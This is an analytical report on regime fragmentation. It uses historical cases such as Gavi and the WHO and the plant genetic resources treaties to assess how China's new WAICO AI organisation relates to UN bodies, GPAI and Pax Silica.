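In the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, ran one programme for vaccine research and another for delivering vaccines to children in poorer countries. Morse and Keohane report that the two coordinated badly and that neither had a mandate to help turn research into products companies would manufacture.

In 1990 five organisations, including the WHO, the World Bank and the UN children's agency UNICEF, set up the Children's Vaccine Initiative to cover the whole process. The WHO first resisted it and then brought it under its control, where it did poorly. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank in the late 1990s, the WHO shut it down. A coalition of health advocates, companies, donors and international agencies then launched Gavi in 2000 as a separate alliance, with $750 million from the Gates Foundation.

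The WHO had reason to fear for its authority, and it did lose some. Other critics worried that a private foundation would decide which diseases received attention. That worry remains because donors still choose what they fund.

Yet the two bodies now depend on each other. The WHO assesses whether vaccines are safe and effective and recommends how to use them, while Gavi pools donors' money so that poorer countries can afford them. Gavi generally pays only for vaccines that the WHO has approved, and the WHO has a seat on Gavi's board. By its own count, Gavi has helped countries vaccinate more than a billion children.

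Morse and Keohane (2014) list the WHO among the losers from contested multilateralism. That is fair as to its authority over vaccines, but an institution can lose influence while its field improves. Gavi took on work that the WHO had failed to organise, and it used the WHO's scientific judgments instead of issuing rival ones.

When the WHO lost its leadership on AIDS, the work stayed divided among several agencies. Donors thought the WHO's approach was too narrowly medical, and in 1996 a joint UN programme, UNAIDS, took over. But the WHO kept a large AIDS department, and the World Bank and the UN Development Programme kept running their own AIDS projects. Unlike Gavi, UNAIDS had to coordinate agencies that still did the work themselves. It helped reduce the stigma of the disease but was less successful at coordination.

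### Plant genetic resources

A company might collect a wild bean in Peru, breed a drought-resistant variety from it and patent the result. Governments have disagreed for decades about whether such a company should pay Peru, and whether Peruvian farmers may save the seed. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor follow the dispute through several institutions.

For most of history, anyone could take a seed and breed from it. Genetic engineering made plant genes look much more valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, so companies and governments began to claim them. Different coalitions then wrote their preferred rules in different places:

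- In 1983 developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to declare all plant genetic resources, including varieties that companies had bred, a common heritage open to everyone. The text was not binding, and eight industrialised countries issued reservations.
- The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave each state control over the genetic resources on its territory. It also required users to share the benefits, a demand that developing countries pressed.
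- The 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required members of the WTO to protect new plant varieties with patents or another effective system. The United States was its strongest backer, and the WTO could enforce it.

Developing countries feared that foreign companies would patent their natural wealth and sell it back to them. Companies feared that after spending years developing a crop, they would have to give it away or hand over much of the profit.

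The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, so the conflict did not arise from separate memberships. The most important exception was the United States, which never ratified the convention. Most other governments took part in both sets of negotiations but sent trade ministers to one and environment ministers to the other. Raustiala and Victor also found that some contradictions were deliberate. In what they call "strategic inconsistency", governments write a rule that clashes with another institution's to force that institution to change.

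The contradictions caused practical trouble for the international gene banks, which store seed samples and had always shared them freely. Under the biodiversity convention, countries could restrict access to their resources. The banks considered separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones. But a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains, so working out what each country had contributed would have been nearly impossible.

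In 2001, governments negotiated a partial repair through the FAO, a treaty that created a shared pool for 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Breeders may use seeds from the pool, but they may have to pay part of the proceeds into a common fund if they sell a product based on them. Governments also tried "savings clauses", provisions that a new treaty leaves obligations under older ones intact, but lawyers still dispute how well these work.

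The repairs continued after Raustiala and Victor's 2004 study. In 2024 governments adopted another treaty, at the World Intellectual Property Organization, which requires patent applicants to disclose where the genetic resources behind their inventions came from.

The contradictions lasted because the coalitions disagreed about who should own and profit from valuable property. Better communication between the secretariats could not have settled that disagreement. The dispute over the gene banks was resolved sooner because both sides wanted breeders to keep improving staple crops, and there was little profit in those crops.

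### Whether the initiator predicted the outcome

In these cases, who proposed a new institution was a poor guide to how much trouble it would cause. The AIIB, whose main sponsor was China, a rival of the United States, began lending with the World Bank in its first year. IRENA was proposed by American allies but took three years to reach a partnership agreement with the IEA. The sharpest conflict of rules, over plant genes, was between developing countries and industrialised ones, including the United States.

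The founders' grievance was a better guide. Faude and Fuss developed their explanation partly from the IRENA and AIIB cases, so those two are not independent tests of it. The other two histories fit it reasonably well. Gavi's founders wanted to fill a gap and eventually coordinated with the WHO, though only after a fight. The coalitions in the plant dispute wanted different rules, and conflict followed. However, a grievance is easier to identify afterwards than in advance, because founders can have several motives and rarely announce them all.

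Also, countries that propose a new body do not always keep control of it. Germany offered about $11 million to host IRENA's headquarters. The United Arab Emirates, a major oil exporter, offered $136 million, and in June 2009 the members chose Abu Dhabi. They also elected a French official as the first interim director. China, by contrast, secured the AIIB's headquarters, its presidency and enough votes to block major decisions. Germany proposed IRENA and China proposed the AIIB, so the rules on voting and money explain the difference better than who had the original idea.

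Who starts an organisation still matters. It affects who refuses to join, as the absence of the United States and Japan from the AIIB shows. If Clark is right, relations between the leading members also affect whether their organisations can cooperate for long. A Chinese initiative is therefore a reason to examine those relations, but it is not enough to predict that the field will split.

### Four tests

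The four histories suggest four questions to ask about any new institution:

- Do its rules conflict with existing ones? Imagine a government or company trying to follow both sets. If complying with one means breaking the other, they conflict. A stricter rule is not a conflict if anyone who meets it also meets the weaker one.
- Does it duplicate work that others already do? The best evidence is in budgets and work programmes, because founding treaties describe tasks too broadly. Two organisations that train officials duplicate each other only if they offer similar courses to the same people.
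- Do its members form a camp opposed to another institution's? Lists of members are a start, but it also matters whether states that belong to both take part in both, and whether either institution penalises membership of the other.
- Does it have working links with the older institutions? A signed agreement is weak evidence. Shared data, joint budgets or one institution's acceptance of the other's assessments are much stronger.

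The first three correspond to the three kinds of harm that fragmentation can do, while working links can reduce all of them. Applied to the histories, the questions give these answers:

| | Conflicting rules | Duplicated tasks | Opposed members | Working links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRENA and the IEA | No, though their advice differed | Some, in data and policy advice | At first, but nearly all IEA members signed | Partnership agreement after three years |
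| AIIB and the World Bank | Few | Yes, both finance infrastructure | Partly, since the United States and Japan stayed out | Joint loans in the first year |
| Gavi and the WHO | No | Little, after a dispute over who should lead | No | WHO seat on the board; use of WHO assessments |
| Treaties on plant genetic resources | Yes | Some, with parallel negotiations | Mostly the same states, in opposed coalitions | Weak until 2001 |

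Conflicting rules are the strongest warning sign that a new body will split a field. They set the plant dispute apart from the other three cases, and they are the hardest problem to fix because somebody has to give up a rule they wanted. Duplication is a weaker sign. The AIIB and the World Bank do similar work and still cooperate, partly because Asia needs more infrastructure than either can finance. Duplication does more damage where money or expert staff are scarce.

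Membership can be a misleading sign of whether two institutions are rivals. The AIIB looked like a rival camp until American allies joined, while the WTO and the biodiversity convention had similar members who wanted different things from each. Working links between institutions are usually a good sign, but they may result from good relations as much as cause them. Institutions that already agree can easily share data, and forcing hostile ones to sign an agreement may achieve little.

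The answers also change with time. In January 2009, the United States opposed IRENA and most of the largest economies had not joined. Four years later, most of the doubters had joined. An institution's first year can show whether its rules conflict with those of an existing institution, but it takes longer to learn whether members use both and whether links between the two survive a disagreement.

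### The limits of four cases

Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so the histories cannot show how much each factor matters on its own. In the plant case, for instance, conflicting rules, opposed coalitions and weak links occurred together. Any one of them might have been enough to cause lasting trouble, or all three might have been needed.

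The cases are not a random sample either, because scholars write more about institutions that caused a dispute or grew important than about those that quietly closed or never had any effect. Three of the four cases here ended in some form of cooperation, but that does not mean three-quarters of new institutions do. Clark's broader study is less exposed to this problem, but its finding is an average and covers only whether organisations pool resources, so it cannot show whether their rules conflict.

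The fields also differ in ways that affect the lessons. Two regulators cannot divide a safety rule the way two development banks can divide the cost of a motorway. The most encouraging case for a China-led institution is about lending, where joint projects benefit both sides. The most discouraging case is about rules, but China did not lead it, and it involved several treaties instead of one new organisation. None of the four histories involves a great power founding a new organisation to write rules its main rival rejected.

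## What WAICO's members, tasks and UN links show so far

By early December 2026 WAICO had no rules. Its Council could not formally meet until three states had ratified the treaty, and only China and Russia had announced their approval. Conflicting rules were the clearest warning sign in the histories of other fields, so the most useful test cannot be applied yet. There is some evidence on the other tests, though much of it concerns intentions.

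The organisers have indicated that they want limited rules. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported, without naming its source, that membership would not put unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with non-members. If WAICO keeps to this, it will rarely require a member to break another institution's rules.

WAICO guidelines weaker than UNESCO's Recommendation would not count as a conflict either, since a government could follow both. There would be a conflict if, for example, WAICO's members agreed to accept each other's safety certificates automatically when some of them had promised elsewhere to accept only certificates from independent laboratories.

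### Where the proposal stood among existing institutions

The most systematic comparison of WAICO with other institutions is the one that Guey and colleagues made in June 2026, a month before the signing. Their orientation index gives up to one point each for sovereignty, development and openness, and takes away up to one each for rights and safety. They also recorded who may join each of the fifteen institutions and texts, and how much formal machinery it has. These are five of the fifteen:

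| | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Emphasis on development (0 to 2) | Formal machinery (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | BRICS members | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
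| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |

As proposed, WAICO resembled the UN's new bodies in its open membership and emphasis on development. It differed from them in orientation, where its score is two points from theirs, compared with one point for GPAI.

Those distances need careful interpretation because three principles raise the score and only two lower it, so the scale runs from −2 to +3 and its midpoint is +0.5. WAICO and GPAI are equally far from that midpoint. The index also treats safety as the opposite of development, although the two need not conflict. If WAICO did more safety testing, its score would move towards GPAI's even if it did nothing about rights.

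Guey and colleagues' main claim is that no operating institution combined membership open to any state, no values test and an agenda centred on development. The only other case they place in that position is China's 2023 Initiative, a statement of principles that scored +1.5. But UNESCO's Recommendation, which is open to every state and has the top score for development, scored +1.0. That half-point gap is the smallest difference the coding can record, so a different judgment on one principle would put the Recommendation level with the Initiative.

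Guey and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's limits. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, and they chose the dimensions in advance. They scored WAICO from a founding statement but several other institutions from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. They have published their data so that others can change the scores.

Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, so all five work in countries that later signed. They declare no competing interests. The paper does not promote WAICO, which ties for last place on formal machinery and which the paper describes as a plausible competitor to Western-led bodies. Still, researchers at a Chinese state university may find it harder to publish hostile conclusions about a flagship government project, so it would be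 useful for someone elsewhere to repeat the coding.

The treaty has made one score out of date. It gives WAICO a charter and voting rules, defines membership, and provides for a Secretariat and a budget. On paper that scores five out of five, one more than GPAI, although the Secretariat and the budget will exist only once the organisation starts work. The orientation score would probably change little. The treaty emphasises sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but brings in human rights only through the UN Charter. Scoring a full point for each of the first four and none for rights gives 3 − 1, or +2.

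Guey and colleagues considered the objection that they had left out the ITU, which has nearly every state as a member and works to close the digital divide. They replied that the ITU is a technical agency, whereas WAICO would be a general organisation for governing AI. The objection has become stronger since the signing, because the functions in the treaty include training, technical standards and a platform for matching buyers with suppliers. These make WAICO look rather more like the kind of agency they excluded.

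### Three predictions and the list of signatories

Guey and colleagues ended with three predictions to check once WAICO took shape. One was that it would impose no political conditions on members. Article 10 of the treaty contains none, as Magliveras confirms. This was an easy prediction, because China had offered membership to any willing government from the start.

They also predicted that the members would mostly be developing countries that had little part in the Western-led bodies. The 37 signatories listed by SESEC comprise 16 states in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC counts Russia as Asian, but the UN places it in the Eastern European group, which would make the figures 15 for Asia and four for Europe. Of the 37, 32 do not belong to the OECD, the G7, GPAI, the Council of Europe or the original network of AI safety institutes.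 The exceptions are Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia.

The remaining prediction was that few states would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Three states, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both. Some lists also show Malaysia as invited to join GPAI, which would make a fourth. GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work in 2024 brought in all 38 OECD countries, but the count stays the same because none of them has signed the Shanghai agreement.

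Before the merger, GPAI had six members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Half of them have signed, but no OECD country has. GPAI asks all its members to share democratic values, so that requirement cannot explain the difference. Wealth, alliances with the United States and less need for outside training are more likely reasons why OECD countries have not signed.

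All three predictions held, but they were not very demanding. Reports were already circulating in June about which regions China's invited countries came from, and Guey and colleagues say they turned this information into predictions. The predictions about developing countries and about GPAI also test much the same thing. All three would have held whether WAICO became a rival to Western institutions, a channel for Chinese aid or a useful supplement to the UN, so a government cannot use them to determine which of these it would be joining.

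### Who signed and who stayed out

Membership of existing groups explains much of the list of signatories. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed, all except India. So did seven of ASEAN's eleven members, all but the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, but BRICS members Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates did not sign. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a closer match, though its members make up only about a quarter of the signatories.

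A Chinese science exchange centre, quoted by SESEC, estimated that the 37 founding members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is generous, since they have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 40%. More than two-fifths of their population lives in China. Of the ten most populous countries, India, the United States, Nigeria and Bangladesh have not signed. Japan, Mexico, Egypt, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and all EU members have not signed either. China has since announced a 38th founding member without naming it, so one of these countries may have signed.

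WAICO does not yet represent the developing world either. About 30 of the Group of 77's 134 members have signed, as have 13 of Africa's 54 states. But participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understated African involvement when they said that WAICO had few African participants. Ten of the original 29 signatories, more than a third, were African. The same participants thought the launch was mainly about appearances and offered no clear commitments. The signatories have yet to answer that criticism.

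Fewer governments probably came to Shanghai without signing than Magliveras's count of more than 100 countries implies. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), a combined total of 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference, and about 80 countries and organisations were at its high-level meeting.

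The pace of signing has also slowed. WAICO gained 29 signatories in a day, eight more in the next two weeks and only one between August and early November. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records who signed for those eight countries. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, five others sent ambassadors, and Vietnam sent the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy. An ambassador's signature has the same legal force as a minister's, but a government that sends a minister usually wants to draw attention to the signing.

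WAICO's signatories do not appear to form a camp opposed to the UN. None of the 37 was among the four governments that voted against the Scientific Panel's members or abstained in February 2026. Two signatories, Kazakhstan and Togo, have members on the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. These governments are using UN institutions alongside WAICO, much as most IEA members later joined IRENA as well.

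The signatories look more like a bloc when compared with the OECD countries, none of which has signed. But they include governments that work closely with the West. Brazil and Indonesia have opened talks on joining the OECD, and Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes. In Ludovika, Hárs attributes Serbia's signature to large Chinese investments in the country, a motive more commercial than ideological. If members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation ratified first while Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya delayed, the working organisation would be far more of a bloc than the list of signatories suggests.

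### WAICO's tasks beside the UN's

WAICO's announced priorities include capacity building and support for the UN. Xinhua reported on 19 July that capacity building would include training, policy exchanges and joint research, and that support for the UN would include carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

| Task | Existing UN work | WAICO's plan | Duplicated or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity building | ITU and UNESCO training; UNESCO's readiness questionnaire; Guterres's proposed fund and network of centres | Training, technical cooperation and joint research | Largely duplicated |
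| Access to technology | A theme of the Global Dialogue | A platform that matches buyers with suppliers | New for AI |
| Technical standards | The ITU writes them | Align members' standards and promote interoperability | Duplicated if WAICO writes its own, useful if it helps members apply existing ones |
| Policy dialogue | The Global Dialogue, open to all UN members | Build consensus among members | Duplicated, but with a power to vote |
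| Ethics | UNESCO's Recommendation | "Ethical" AI is among its purposes | Too vague to judge |
| Open-source AI | A theme of the Global Dialogue | Joint development | Partly new |
| Risk assessment | The Scientific Panel | Addressing risks is a purpose, but assessing them is not a listed function | Not duplicated |

Duplication in capacity building need not do much harm, because poor countries need far more training than anyone offers. China has pledged 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. Divided equally among the Group of 77's members, that would be seven or eight places per country each year. A ministry could fill those and the UN's places too, unless the courses all required the same few officials.

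Those places and the application centres that Xi promised belong to China, though, and WAICO may never manage them. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* lists the six partners as ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Each already has its own meetings and officials. Unless China hands some of these programmes to WAICO, the new Secretariat will have to find work that neither the UN nor the Chinese government is already doing.

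WAICO's platform for matching buyers with suppliers is the part of its work most likely to complement the UN's. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, has run WIPO GREEN, a marketplace for environmental technology, since 2013, but none of the UN's new AI bodies has the job of bringing buyers and suppliers together. How much WAICO's platform adds will depend on who may advertise on it. A Kenyan hospital, for example, would gain more from comparing Chinese, Indian and French software than from a catalogue of Chinese products.

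The platform will also depend on what companies are willing to supply. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in the CEIAS collection that Chinese developers have gained users by releasing models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot charge much for models that anyone can run, and she doubts that these companies earn enough to keep competing. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought Chinese companies were already moving towards a mixture of open and restricted releases. If the best models stopped being free, the platform could become mainly a place for companies to sell them, although it is meant to widen access.

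China has continued to use the UN for work on AI testing and standards. At the ITU's summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. This was days before the signing in Shanghai, and waiting would have given WAICO a first project. But the following week, at the Shanghai conference, China's main economic planning agency published its own plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. China does not seem to have decided which work belongs in which institution.

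SESEC describes a division of work within China, with the World Data Organization, in Beijing, as the centre for data governance and WAICO as the centre for AI development. This may keep WAICO's agenda narrower, but it also gives governments another body to follow. Data rules and AI rules often overlap, for instance when a hospital wants to train a model on patients' records.

WAICO leaves the assessment of AI's dangers to others, at least for now. It also covers only civilian AI, so it does not fill the largest gap in the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, which is military AI.

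### Ties with the UN since the signing

In July, Xinhua's unnamed source said only that WAICO's members would explore cooperation with the UN and other organisations. Guo Jiakun's statement of 9 November, as reported by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, did not mention an agreement with a UN body. Neither did Sputnik when it reported Russia's acceptance ten days later. Such brief statements could easily omit a small arrangement with one UN office, so they are only weak evidence that WAICO has no agreement with a UN body.

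WAICO could hardly have formal ties with the UN yet, because it cannot sign a relationship agreement or take up observer status until its treaty is in force. It also could not have made a submission to the first Global Dialogue, which took place before the treaty was signed. Its first opportunity will be the consultations before the second session, in May 2027. If too few signatories have ratified the treaty by then, China might have to make a submission on their behalf.

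Other new organisations also waited for UN observer status. The General Assembly made IRENA an observer in December 2011, 17 months after its treaty entered into force, and the AIIB in December 2018, almost three years after it opened. WAICO's lack of observer status five months after its signing is therefore very weak evidence of its intentions.

GPAI started faster because it needed no ratifications, and UNESCO joined it as an observer in December 2020, six months after its launch. WAICO's Council will also be able to admit intergovernmental organisations as observers. If it offered UNESCO and the ITU seats at its first session, they could tell members about existing guidance before the Council wrote its own. This would require almost nothing of WAICO, so a long delay after the treaty took effect would be hard to excuse.

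The UN would also have to manage its side of the cooperation. A participant in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. That role would suit WAICO's stated aim of convergence with the UN process. But the UN would need officials to attend the Council, read its drafts and point out contradictions, and the General Assembly gave its AI bodies little money for such work.

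### GPAI and Pax Silica under the same tests

If these tests are fair, they should work as well for institutions that Western governments founded. GPAI and Pax Silica are useful comparisons because both began outside the UN and neither admits every state. GPAI is the closer match to WAICO, which SESEC calls GPAI's developing-country counterpart. GPAI works without a treaty, under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which its governing Council could revise without approval from national parliaments.

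| | WAICO | GPAI | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting rules | None adopted yet | None, since it has mostly produced research and advice | No direct conflict with UN texts, though members coordinate export controls |
| Duplicated tasks | Training, policy dialogue and possibly standards | Considerable overlap with the OECD until the 2024 merger | Little overlap with the UN's AI bodies |
| Opposed members | No OECD countries, but no ban on joining other groups | A values test, with China and Russia outside | US officials drafted a letter asking partners to choose |
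| Working links with the UN | Promised, with none announced in the official statements of July and November | UNESCO became an observer within six months | None announced |

GPAI does well on links but badly on duplication, because its members spent four years paying for projects that overlapped with the OECD's before they merged the two. Its values test also excluded most of the world, although it did not stop Brazil, Senegal and Serbia from signing the Shanghai agreement. If WAICO duplicates some of the UN's training for a few years, it will have done no more than GPAI did with the OECD's work.

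Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains, so it hardly duplicates the UN's work and its lack of UN links matters less. It does worst on the test of opposed members, because of the draft letter. WAICO's organisers have promised to leave members free to cooperate with outsiders, so the Chinese organisation has so far done better on this test than the American one. That promise will be harder to keep if a member does something China dislikes.

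Pax Silica and WAICO also face similar doubts about what they will deliver. Several participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or a plan, and thought its funding too small for its ambitions. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American models after the US government delayed the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5. In the CEIAS collection, Blablová suggests that such sudden changes make China look like the steadier partner. A government worried about losing access has a practical reason to join both groups. Some participants in the discussion feared that the two groups together would make it harder to discuss AI governance as anything except a contest between Washington and Beijing.
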